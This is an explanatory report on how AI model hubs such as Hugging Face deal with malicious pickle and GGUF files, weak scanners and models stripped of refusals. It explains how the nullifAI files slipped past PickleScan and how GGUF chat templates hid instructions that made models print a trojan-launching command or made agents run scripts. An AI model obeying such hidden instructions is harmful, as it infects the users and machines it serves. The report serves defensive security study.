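# How AI model hubs handle malicious files, faked origins and models stripped of safety training

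## What model hubs are and what they check

A model hub is a website that stores trained AI models from many makers and offers them for download. Companies and university groups publish their models on hubs, and programmers download them to run on their own machines or build into products. Hubs mostly hold open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), run them and change them. People can also train such a model further and upload the result, called a fine-tune. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single well-known release often leads to thousands of fine-tunes and converted copies.

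Model hubs resemble app stores, but a visitor can check much less. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading the several billion numbers in it, so users have to rely on the uploader's name, the download count and whatever checks the hub has run.

### What a repository contains

Every model on a hub has a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of all changes to them. The model's weights take up nearly all of the space. A program saves the weights by serializing them, which means writing data from memory to a file in a form that another program can load. Loading the file is called deserialization. Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format and, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. A pickle file can run code when it loads, whereas a safetensors file holds only numbers and their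 description and doesn't run code. GGUF packs a whole language model into one file, which suits people who run models on personal computers.

The weights come with smaller files. A configuration file specifies the model's architecture, such as the number and width of its layers. A tokenizer file lists the pieces that the software splits text into before the model processes it. Chat models also need a chat template, a short script that combines the messages between user and model into a single text for the model to process. Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that every GGUF file contains such a template and that the software applies it to each prompt.

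Some repositories also hold custom loading code, Python files that run when the model loads, if the user allows it. This code has the same privileges as any other Python program on the user's computer. A configuration file could fully describe early neural networks because they consisted of standard layers. According to Siddiq and colleagues, authors now need custom code because newer models often have parts of their own, such as an unusual way of encoding each word's position. Without the program that applies the weights, every user would have to rebuild it by hand. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) on Hugging Face, the largest hub.

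### From upload to the user's computer

Anyone with an account on Hugging Face or ModelScope can create a repository and upload model weights without prior review. Each upload is a commit, an entry in the repository's record of changes. On Hugging Face, each commit triggers a round of scans that can take up to a few minutes. The file has no badge until the scans finish, but a missing badge can also mean that the scan failed.

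A user may then find the model by searching the site, where the scan results appear next to the files. Many users never see that page. A programmer can put the repository's name in a line of code, and a software library downloads the files and saves them on the computer for reuse. The library then deserializes the weights and, with the user's permission, runs any custom loading code. A GGUF file requires fewer steps. A program such as Ollama or LM Studio opens the file, reads the template inside and starts the conversation.

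Users convert popular models to other formats, shrink them to fit smaller computers or fine-tune them again, then upload the results under their own names, on the same hub or a different one. Some hubs also mirror repositories, serving copies from their own machines. If the first hub removes the original, the mirrors stay up until somebody takes them down separately, and downloaded files stay on users' computers.

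### The main hubs

The incidents and comparisons that matter most for understanding how hubs handle harmful models involve seven sites. These sites vary widely in size and in what people use them for.

| Hub | Operator | Country | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | United States | Models of all kinds; 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026 |
| ModelScope | Alibaba Cloud | China | Models of all kinds; over 170,000 in April 2026 |
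| OpenCSG | OpenCSG | China | Models of all kinds; 192,556 repositories in a count published in 2026 |
| Civitai | Civitai | United States | Mainly image-generation models and fine-tunes of them |
| Ollama | Ollama | United States | Language models packaged for Ollama's own program |
| Kaggle | Google | United States | Data-science competitions, datasets and models |
| GitHub | Microsoft | United States | Mainly source code, including code that loads models |

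Hugging Face is far larger than the other hubs with a known count. Nvidia has agreed to buy it in a deal due to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, put its size at more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users. The table's more exact figure comes from Düzgün, who scanned every public model repository on the site. Siddiq and colleagues had put the number at around 2.1 million in January 2026, so the hub grew by more than half within the year, adding roughly 3,500 repositories a day, too many for any staff to review by hand.

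ModelScope's ownership is less clear than the table suggests. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) presents it as a platform of Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese retail group. ModelScope's own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026), describes the hub as neutral and non-profit, founded by Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional association. The report's Chinese edition, *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* by 戴, 周 and colleagues (2026), reports over 170,000 models and over 25 million users. That is more users than Hugging Face has, but about a twentieth as many models. Siddiq and colleagues could list only 68,736 repositories on ModelScope. Different dates and ways of counting may explain the difference between the two ModelScope counts.

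OpenCSG has grown partly by copying repositories from other sites. It added a feature for this in 2024, and Siddiq and colleagues link a jump in new repositories that summer to the feature. Such copying can spread a harmful file from one hub to another even if its author never chose to put it there.

### Three harms

The word "malicious" is too broad for AI models, because they can cause damage in quite different ways and to different people.

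A malicious file runs code on the computer of the person who loads it. This malware may be in a pickle file or in the custom loading code next to it, and it can steal passwords or give an attacker remote control. The model itself might still work well.

A malicious model does harm through its output. It may have a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, or its chat template may add instructions that the user never sees. Düzgün found five harmful repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), three of them were meant to make AI agents download and run a script. An agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself, often with permission to use the computer. Because the agent runs the script, the attack can work without anything in the model file being executed.

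A stripped model lacks its safeguards and works as its page advertises, so the person who downloads it gets what they wanted and any victim is somebody else. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. An abliterated model is an open-weight model whose weights someone has edited so that it no longer refuses. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". People disagree over whether a hub should host these models at all, while there is little such disagreement about files that steal passwords.

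A repository can fall into more than one of these categories. In Düzgün's scan, both repositories that carried a trojan (a malicious program disguised as something harmless) advertised models without safeguards.

### Three defences

Scanning means running a program over uploaded files to look for signs of malicious content. It works best on malicious files because they contain instructions that a program can recognise. Backdoors in the weights and edits that make a model stop refusing consist only of numbers, so they contain no such instructions.

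Provenance is evidence of who made a file, what they made it from, and whether it has changed since. On Hugging Face, authors can sign their commits with a cryptographic key. Hugging Face says a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. The hub also gives organisations verified badges, which Siddiq and colleagues describe as confirming identity without any security audit. Both help users who want a particular company's model to avoid impostors. They do little against models stripped of safety training, because the people who upload these models usually state openly what they are.

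In a takedown, a host removes or disables something it hosts. Takedowns can deal with all three harms, but they start only after someone has noticed the problem and decided that it breaks a rule. They also affect only the host's own copy.

### What Hugging Face scans for, and what a warning does

Hugging Face uses five scanners to detect malicious content. One of them, the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, checks every file at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The company acknowledges on its page about pickle files that ClamAV does not cover attacks through that format, but the page is outdated and still presents safetensors as an experiment. Cisco, the network company that develops ClamAV, has since announced an updated engine with custom detection for the Hub. The engine scans AI models and all other public files.

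PickleScan reads the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and extracts the imports, the outside functions that the file would call when loaded. The Hub shows this list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face calls the method "not 100% foolproof", maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and tells users that they are responsible for the final check.

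Two security companies also provide scanners. Code inside a weights file is often harmless, so JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds to see whether it does harm, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for attacks in pickle files and in the format of Keras, another library for building models. Hugging Face says Guardian also draws on reports from people who look for such flaws for a reward. The newest addition is VirusTotal, a Google service that collects results from many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would appear next to files on the Hub, so users can check them before downloading.

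These tools concentrate on model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar programs on around 45,000 repositories with custom code, and the programs flagged nothing in the Python code that runs when a model is loaded. That code may have been clean, but the tools mostly do not analyse such code.

Hugging Face's documentation, as of July 2026, describes a badge on files found unsafe, a message that warns visitors, and advice to the repository's owner to delete the file. It mentions no block on downloads, either after a bad result or while a scan is still running. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its own tool, likewise describes the protection as "a little tag" next to unsafe files. Protect AI pointed out in 2024 that anyone who fetched a model through a program saw no warning, and the model simply loaded.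 Protect AI sells a competing safeguard, but Hugging Face's scanning pages still mention only warnings on the website.

An automatic block could stop people from using harmless models. JFrog gives the example of a harmless test model that the Hub had marked "Unsafe". JFrog offers blocking as a separate product, a gateway through which a company can route its employees' downloads. On the Hub, a dangerous file stays available until its owner deletes it or Hugging Face takes it down. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found.

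### Three kinds of fragmentation

Popular models are usually available on several hubs at once. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), reports about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face in 2026, and more than 3 billion across all platforms since their release. Because the two figures cover different periods, they can't be used to work out how much traffic goes to other hubs. A file taken down from one hub can remain available on another. On 29 November 2026, after Hugging Face had disabled the five harmful repositories, KIberblick found one of the files still available on Ollama. Its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, matched exactly. Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues examined as of October 2025, only Hugging Face had comprehensive automated scanning.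 Some security products are also limited to Hugging Face models, including the one in JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*.

The variety of file formats would complicate scanning even if there were only one hub. JFrog lists nine model types to scan, including pickle, GGUF and several formats that belong to a single programming library. Each stores its contents differently and can hide different things, so a scanner that handles pickle well may not detect problems in the template of a GGUF file.

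Hubs are also subject to different laws. Hugging Face is an American company and ModelScope a Chinese one, and both have users in countries with other rules. One country may permit a file that another requires hosts to remove, and an order against one company does not automatically bind the operator of a mirror abroad. These differences matter most for models stripped of safety training and for image models that people use to abuse others, and least for password-stealing code, which hardly any host wants to keep.

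The idea that fragmentation makes everything worse needs testing. Identical files have identical fingerprints on every hub, so hosts could in principle share lists of what they have removed. A single hub would also give attackers a single target. Some failures may have nothing to do with fragmentation, such as when a scanner checks a malicious file and misses it. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 can be compared by who found the problem, how long it stayed online, how often people downloaded it, and what happened to copies elsewhere. If outsiders keep finding malicious files on the hub with the most scanners, the problem starts inside that hub. Fragmentation is responsible for a good part of the problem if copies regularly stay online elsewhere after a takedown.

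## Pickle files: the nullifAI models and the limits of scanning

Most malicious models found on Hugging Face are pickle files. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) cites a 2024 JFrog estimate of 95%. Companies and universities have built more than half a dozen tools to counter these files, and several groups have tested the tools on the same collections. Pickle files therefore offer the best evidence of how well scanning works.

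### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding something that a program had in memory. When another program loads the file, Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. There are 68 kinds of instruction. Most do routine work, such as creating a number, adding an item to a list or placing an intermediate result on a stack for later instructions to use. A few use code from outside the file. An import instruction fetches a function by name from the Python libraries on the user's computer, and a call instruction runs that function with values from the stack.

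Legitimate models need these calls. A PyTorch model consists of layers and large grids of numbers, and Python has to call PyTorch's own functions to rebuild them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose developers register a function that reads weights from a file. Python writes the function's name and arguments into the pickle when a user saves the model, and it calls the function when somebody loads the model. The format doesn't limit these calls to model-related functions, so an attacker can name one that starts another program.

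Hugging Face points out that a pickle file cannot contain its own functions and can only refer to ones that Python can already find. This restricts attackers very little, because some built-in Python functions run any text as a program, and the file can supply the text. The code runs during loading, before the user has asked the model anything. If the rest of the file holds a complete set of weights, the model then works normally and the user has no reason to be suspicious. Security researchers have warned about malicious pickle files since 2011.

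### The nullifAI models

Hugging Face's main tool against such files is PickleScan, which it developed with Microsoft. PickleScan compares a file's imports with a denylist of dangerous functions and an allowlist of harmless ones, and treats any import on neither list as suspicious. This works only if the scanner reads the same instructions that Python will run.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face containing code that connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever was at the other end control of the user's computer. The Hub's scanners had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

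The files used a different compression format from PyTorch's usual one, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The instructions inside also began with the malicious code and became invalid shortly after it. PickleScan at that time checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced an error and no warning. Python's loader doesn't check the whole file first. It runs instructions until it reaches one it can't read, and by then the malicious code has run.

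ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files, identical except for damage near the end of one. PickleScan warned about the intact file but reported only an error for the damaged one. Loading the damaged file also failed, but only after its code had run.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to also detect threats in broken files. ReversingLabs gave no upload date or download count, so it is unclear how long the models had been online and whether they had any victims. There were probably few victims, because the models did not imitate a popular one and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the unusual archives, so a user would have had to unpack them first. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes Zanki, an engineer at ReversingLabs,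 who thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack.

ReversingLabs did not say whether other hubs had copies. Some researchers have copies, since Ohayon and colleagues later tested their own detector on four files from the two repositories. They also ran PickleScan, which caught four of the five real malicious files in that test. Neither ClamAV nor a search of VirusTotal's records for the files' fingerprints caught any.

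The repair to PickleScan dealt with broken files, but its denylist can still have gaps. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had already found that the list omitted some functions that could run code. In September 2025 Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners did not detect it. The file used a function that could replace the model with another one from the internet. JFrog describes a model on the Hub that worked similarly. The scanners had marked it as safe, but when loaded it fetched a second, malicious model. To avoid gaps, a denylist would have to cover every risky function in every Python library a user might have installed, which Trail of Bits considers impossible in practice.

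### Ninety-one malicious models or 51,700

Estimates of how many bad models Hugging Face holds differ by a factor of several hundred. The lowest of the large-scale counts comes from *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detection system called MalHug. The system ran for more than three months on a mirror of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and covered 705,991 models.

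MalHug starts like an ordinary scanner, by searching files for risky functions. It then converts the suspicious parts back into readable code and traces how data moves through them. If information about the user's computer ends up in a function that sends data over the internet, for instance, the code is probably stealing it. MalHug also searches for known patterns of malicious commands. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand and were left with 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and the other 15 used a feature of the Keras library that lets a model carry its own code.

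Protect AI reported a much larger number. Its *4M Models Scanned* covers 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, up to 1 April 2025. The company's scanner, Guardian, had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, nearly 4% of repositories had at least one issue.

The two projects counted different things. Protect AI treats any ability to run unexpected code as unsafe, "regardless of intent", because attackers can disguise harmful code as innocent and a scanner that classified code by intent would sometimes be wrong. Zhao and colleagues counted only models whose code did something that a reviewer judged to be an attack. Protect AI's total also depends on what its scanner can detect. In an earlier scan in 2024, Protect AI used its ModelScan tool to check more than 400,000 models and found 3,354, less than 1%,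 with functions that can run code. It has since added new kinds of detection and more file formats, so its two totals do not show that the Hub became more dangerous.

| Count | What it includes | Number found | Number searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Models with malicious code, after review by hand | 91 | 705,991 models |
| Protect AI, 2024 | Models with functions that can run code | 3,354 | Over 400,000 models |
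| JFrog, March 2025 | Models that carried the label "suspicious" | Over 28,000 | Models on Hugging Face |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with at least one "unsafe/suspicious" issue | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories |

"Flagged" therefore means only that a scanner found something on its list. "Unsafe" is a label that a scanner or hub gives to more serious findings, under rules that differ between tools. "Malicious" is a judgement about what the code does and why somebody put it there, and usually a person has to make it.

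A single Python function, getattr, accounts for much of the gap between the number of models flagged and the number that are malicious. It fetches a part of an object by its name, so an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function. But programmers use it constantly for ordinary purposes, and many image-recognition models need it to load. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses of getattr in models and found none that were malicious. JFrog reported in March 2025 that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false alarms, many of them due to getattr. JFrog sells a scanner that it advertises as more precise, but researchers without a stake in its product have since found the same pattern. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 8,859 pickle files with a scan result on Hugging Face, which had labelled 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution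 and 21 as unsafe. They inspected all 21 files labelled unsafe by hand and found that every one was harmless.

This happened to models from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, including one that rates the severity of security flaws. In a forum post, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, CIRCL asked Hugging Face how to report a label that it was "pretty sure" was wrong. Somebody who was not certain of the procedure either replied with a pointer to the general documentation.

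Manual review does not settle every case. Some of the code that MalHug caught came from researchers who wanted to show that an attack was possible. One account had uploaded ten models labelled as research, with a warning not to download them. Loading one still opened a connection to an outside server, and the servers were in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Zhao and colleagues counted these models as malicious. Experts also make mistakes. Qin and colleagues rechecked the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected as malicious and found one that did nothing harmful.

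### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even a quite accurate scanner can be wrong nearly every time it flags a model. In a hypothetical example, a hub has 3 million repositories, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
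| Harmless | 29,999 | 2,969,901 | 2,999,900 |
| Total | 30,094 | 2,969,906 | 3,000,000 |

Of the 30,094 alarms on this hub, 29,999 (99.7%) flag harmless models. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 2,500 hours to check them all, which is more than a year of full-time work.

Catching more of the malicious repositories would hardly change this. A scanner that caught all 100 would still raise 29,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless repository in 31,600. Scanning fewer harmless files helps more. If only a tenth of the repositories held pickle files, and all 100 malicious ones were among them, a scanner that ignored the rest would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 33 would be real.

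The daily work looks more manageable than the backlog. Hugging Face gains about 3,500 repositories a day. At the assumed rates, scanning them would produce about 35 false alarms a day and one real detection every nine days, which a small team could check by hand. The true workload would be larger because the Hub also scans every change to existing repositories.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is also lower than any rate researchers have measured for PickleScan. PickleScan wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless files in one collection, 29% in another, and all of them in the collection that Ohayon and colleagues put together. The rate depends heavily on the models tested, since a collection with many image-recognition models will contain many uses of getattr. Test results for scanners are therefore hard to compare unless the tools ran on the same files.

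JFrog warns that people learn to ignore the "suspicious" label when they see it on widely used, legitimate models. It cites a model that could run any command on the user's computer but had only that label, the same one given to thousands of harmless models. Automatic blocking would not depend on users' attention, but in the example above it would take down almost 30,000 harmless repositories to stop 95 malicious ones.

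### Permitting only known functions

A denylist fails when an attacker finds a function that nobody thought to list. An allowlist rejects everything that is not on it. PyTorch has used an allowlist-based loader by default since version 2.6. The loader accepts a small set of functions that PyTorch needs and stops with an error if a file tries to import anything else. Because it checks each import during loading, it does not have to predict how Python will read the file.

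Kellas and colleagues tested this restricted loader on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. It stopped all the malicious models but loaded only 157 (62.3%) of the benign ones. It loaded every benign model from 12 libraries and none from the other four: two versions of the YOLO image-recognition software, flair for text and PyAnnote for audio. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had a model that the loader would reject. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in March 2025.

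When a loader wrongly rejects a model, the user's program stops working. PyTorch lets users add functions to the allowlist, but they must decide for themselves which are safe. The maintainers of flair turned off the restricted loader in their library so that their models would load, which leaves the Hub's scanners as the only protection for anyone who loads one.

PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to avoid this by making a separate allowlist for each library. It works from the library's source code and needs no information about how the model was trained. It first finds the class, or blueprint, that defines the model. It then works out what types of object the model can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them, and repeats this for each type it discovers. The resulting policy has one list of what a file may import and another of the functions it may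 call. For the libraries in the test, the policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls.

If a file imports something the policy does not cover, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if the model later uses the placeholder. Many models contain leftover training records that are not needed to run them, so this lets PickleBall load models that a stricter loader would reject.

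PickleBall also stopped all 84 malicious models, and it loaded 201 of the 252 benign ones, or 79.8%. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, none of which PyTorch's restricted loader could open. It failed to load 44 of the 63 YOLO models because their files refer to the same components by inconsistent names. Making a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and loading became only slightly slower. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis would work, so a hub could not yet simply switch PickleBall on for every model.

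Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall trusts the library's source code, so if an attacker has tampered with the library, the policy will permit the attacker's functions too. The objection is fair, but anyone who installs a tampered library is already running the attacker's code, even without loading a model. Kellas and colleagues themselves raise a more relevant weakness, which is that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way. They knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's restricted loader.

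Fickling, Trail of Bits' tool, takes a middle course by using one allowlist for all machine learning models. Its developers examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face and found that most use the same few imports. They allowed the harmless ones and excluded any function that could run code, change other objects or load further pickle data. In their own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and accepted 99% of the clean ones.

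In a test by Qin and colleagues, by contrast, Fickling flagged 99.5% of the benign models. They attribute this to its default allowlist, which permits only a few basic Python types, so they apparently did not use the machine-learning allowlist that Trail of Bits had tested. Trail of Bits' test was also fairly easy, because its staff made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones. Its 99% result shows that a short allowlist can cover most popular models, but it is weaker evidence about unusual models, which also cause trouble for PyTorch's loader.

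### Looking at how a file uses its functions

PickleScan and the allowlists judge a file by the names of the functions it imports. Two newer scanners use other information. SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, ignores the names and calculates what share of a file's instructions each kind makes up. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, then compares these shares with those in files that people have labelled. The researchers trained it on files from a collection of 648 benign and 79 malicious pickle files from Hugging Face.

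On files from the same collection that were not used in training, the best version caught 87.5% of malicious files and wrongly flagged about 3% of benign ones. It also caught all nine files that the researchers built, following earlier work, to get past existing scanners. On the PickleBall project's collection, it caught 93% of malicious files but wrongly flagged 39% of benign ones, while PickleScan caught 97% and wrongly flagged 7%.

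Ohayon and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. They report an F1 score of 81.22% for SafePickle on the PickleBall collection and 76.09% for PickleBall itself. PickleScan scored higher than both, with 86.79%. SafePickle's score is also hard to reconcile with its error rates, which would give an F1 score of about 59% on 255 benign and 82 malicious files. The classifier seems to have learned what files in its own collection look like, and benign files from elsewhere often look different. It would need far more varied examples before a hub could rely on it.

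DITTO, which Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, examines what a file does with each function. It opens the file with the model's own software library, so it finds the same pickle data a user's program would. It then follows the instructions in order but only simulates the risky ones, recording what each would have done and which earlier steps it depended on. It discards everything unrelated to a risky step, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average. A language model reads what remains and judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else. When an image-recognition model uses getattr to fetch one of its own parts, DITTO can recognise this as normal.

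Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. It scanned all of them, missed no malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7%. It missed none of the malicious files that it could read, but PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed on seven malicious examples with unusual packaging. Unreadable files are also a practical problem for hubs. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found on Hugging Face, 685 had no valid scan result, so visitors to the site could not have known that all 685 were harmless.

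| Tool | Test files | Malicious files missed | Benign files wrongly flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues: 252 benign, 84 malicious | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Same | 0% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | Same | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| SafePickle, trained on other files | Ohayon and colleagues: 255 benign, 82 malicious | 7.0% | 39.2% |
| PickleScan | Same | 2.8% | 7.5% |
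| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues: 959 benign, 92 malicious; unreadable files left out | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling, default settings | Same | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Same | 0% | 0.7% |

DITTO has the best results in the table, although its developers assembled the test and included two attacks they had invented. Its accuracy depends on the language model it uses. The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes, and with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious models. Most hubs would not want such variation in a security check. The 24 missed models were demonstrations that ran a harmless command, so the misses in effect reflect a different definition of "malicious".

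An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still recognised the attack, but one attempt is weak evidence that it would withstand attackers who can keep trying. DITTO shows its reasoning and the steps behind it, so a person can check a doubtful result. It takes about four seconds per file, while PickleScan takes a fifth of a second. A single machine running DITTO would need about four hours to scan a day's 3,500 new repositories if each had one pickle file, so speed should not prevent a hub from using it.

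Even an error rate of 0.7% leaves many false alarms on a large hub. If 300,000 of the 3 million repositories in the illustrative example held pickle files, DITTO would wrongly flag about 2,100 of them. A hub could reasonably use it to decide which files a person should look at first, but automatic removal would take down about 20 harmless repositories for every malicious one.

### How much pickle remains

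Scanning would matter less if people stopped using pickle, and many have for new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues used nearly the same threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of these 10,023 repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. This latest figure excludes the repositories in the earlier count, most of which are still on the Hub and still being downloaded, so it does not show that pickle's share of the whole Hub fell by that much.

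The danger is also somewhat lower than the earlier figure suggests, because more than half of those repositories also offered the same model in safetensors, so users could avoid the pickle version. About 21% of all popular repositories had only pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

Pickle is still used for small files even where the weights are in safetensors. People who fine-tune a language model often upload their training settings with it as a pickle file, and Kellas and colleagues found such files next to fine-tunes of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. These uploads may help explain why Ohayon and colleagues counted 1.3 million new pickle files on Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 new safetensors files.

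According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw that it could ban pickle or do nothing, but chose to keep the format and make it as safe as possible. A ban would remove the problem for new uploads but also affect reputable publishers. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM released pickle files in the year that Qin and colleagues studied, and the most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month. Hugging Face could start by banning pickle for training settings, which are little more than a list of options and would fit in a plain text file.

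## Files that run no code: the GGUF trojan of November 2026 and hidden behaviour

Safetensors and GGUF avoid pickle's main danger because neither format has an instruction for importing or calling a function. Attackers can still use such files to carry a harmful program or to change what a model writes. The two trojan files that Düzgün found on Hugging Face in November 2026 did both. Loading them ran no code, and the trojan inside started only if a user ran a command that the model had printed.

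### How safetensors and GGUF store a model

A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header is a plain-text list of the model's tensors, the grids of numbers that make up its weights, with each tensor's name, dimensions, number type, and the positions where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is data. A program loads the model by reading the header and copying each tensor's data into memory as numbers, so it never executes anything from the file.

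The list must account for every byte of the data. Suppose it places one tensor in bytes 0 to 4,000 and another in bytes 4,000 to 6,000, but the data section is 6,500 bytes long. The last 500 bytes belong to no tensor, so the loader does not open the file. Düzgün explains that this rule stops an attacker from adding a program to the end of a safetensors file.

A GGUF file also begins with a header, followed by metadata such as the model's architecture, tokenizer and chat template. A table then gives the position of each tensor, and the tensors themselves, which hold the weights, come last. Programs such as llama.cpp, the open-source software that many desktop tools use to run GGUF models, use these positions to load the tensors and ignore any data after them. An attacker can therefore put a program after the last tensor without affecting the model, and the user sees no warning.

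The chat template is the only part of a GGUF file that is supposed to run. In 2024 a researcher reported a flaw in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp. It let a template run any code on the user's computer. The developers fixed the flaw by restricting what templates can do. A template in a properly restricted engine can only produce text, but that text goes straight into the model's input. Safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file, so switching formats does not prevent attacks through templates.

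Safetensors cannot rule out data hidden in the weights either. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. The safetensors loader would accept such a file because every byte belongs to a tensor. The malware would do nothing until another program extracted and ran it.

About 89.5% of the quantised models on Hugging Face are in GGUF format, according to Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. Quantised models take up less space because they store each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually release only full-precision weights and leave the conversion to volunteers, so users are accustomed to downloading GGUF files from strangers. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* points out that users tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

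### Five repositories out of 3.27 million

Düzgün, who publishes under the name Malspark, ran the scan on 26 November 2026. Of the Hub's 3.27 million public model repositories, 226,310 contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scan fetched only the header and the end of each GGUF file and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then checked the suspicious results by hand and set aside repositories made for research or security testing.

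Five malicious repositories remained, about one in every 45,000 repositories with GGUF files. The true number could be higher, because the scan looked for suspicious templates and extra bytes but could not detect a backdoor in the weights. All five advertised "uncensored" models, which attract users because they answer requests that the originals refuse. The repositories belonged to two uploaders, who used different methods.

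| Method | Repositories | Uploaded | Downloads by 27 November | What had to happen before any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan inside the model file | 2 | 22 and 24 November | 1,946 | The user runs a command that the model prints |
| Hidden instruction to agents | 3 | 21 and 22 November | 482 | An agent follows the instruction and has permission to run commands |

The account behind the trojan was new. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models people expected soon. The uploader may have planned to add malicious files once the real models came out and users began searching for them.

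The other two repositories held working models with an 11.47 MB Windows program after the weights. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that about 10.25 MB of the program was a copy of Tor, software that hides where internet traffic comes from and goes to. The trojan could steal passwords saved in a browser, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It could not start by itself. The uploader added a hidden message to the chat template that instructed the model to begin every answer with a certain command. Running that command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. People who only chatted with the model were not infected.

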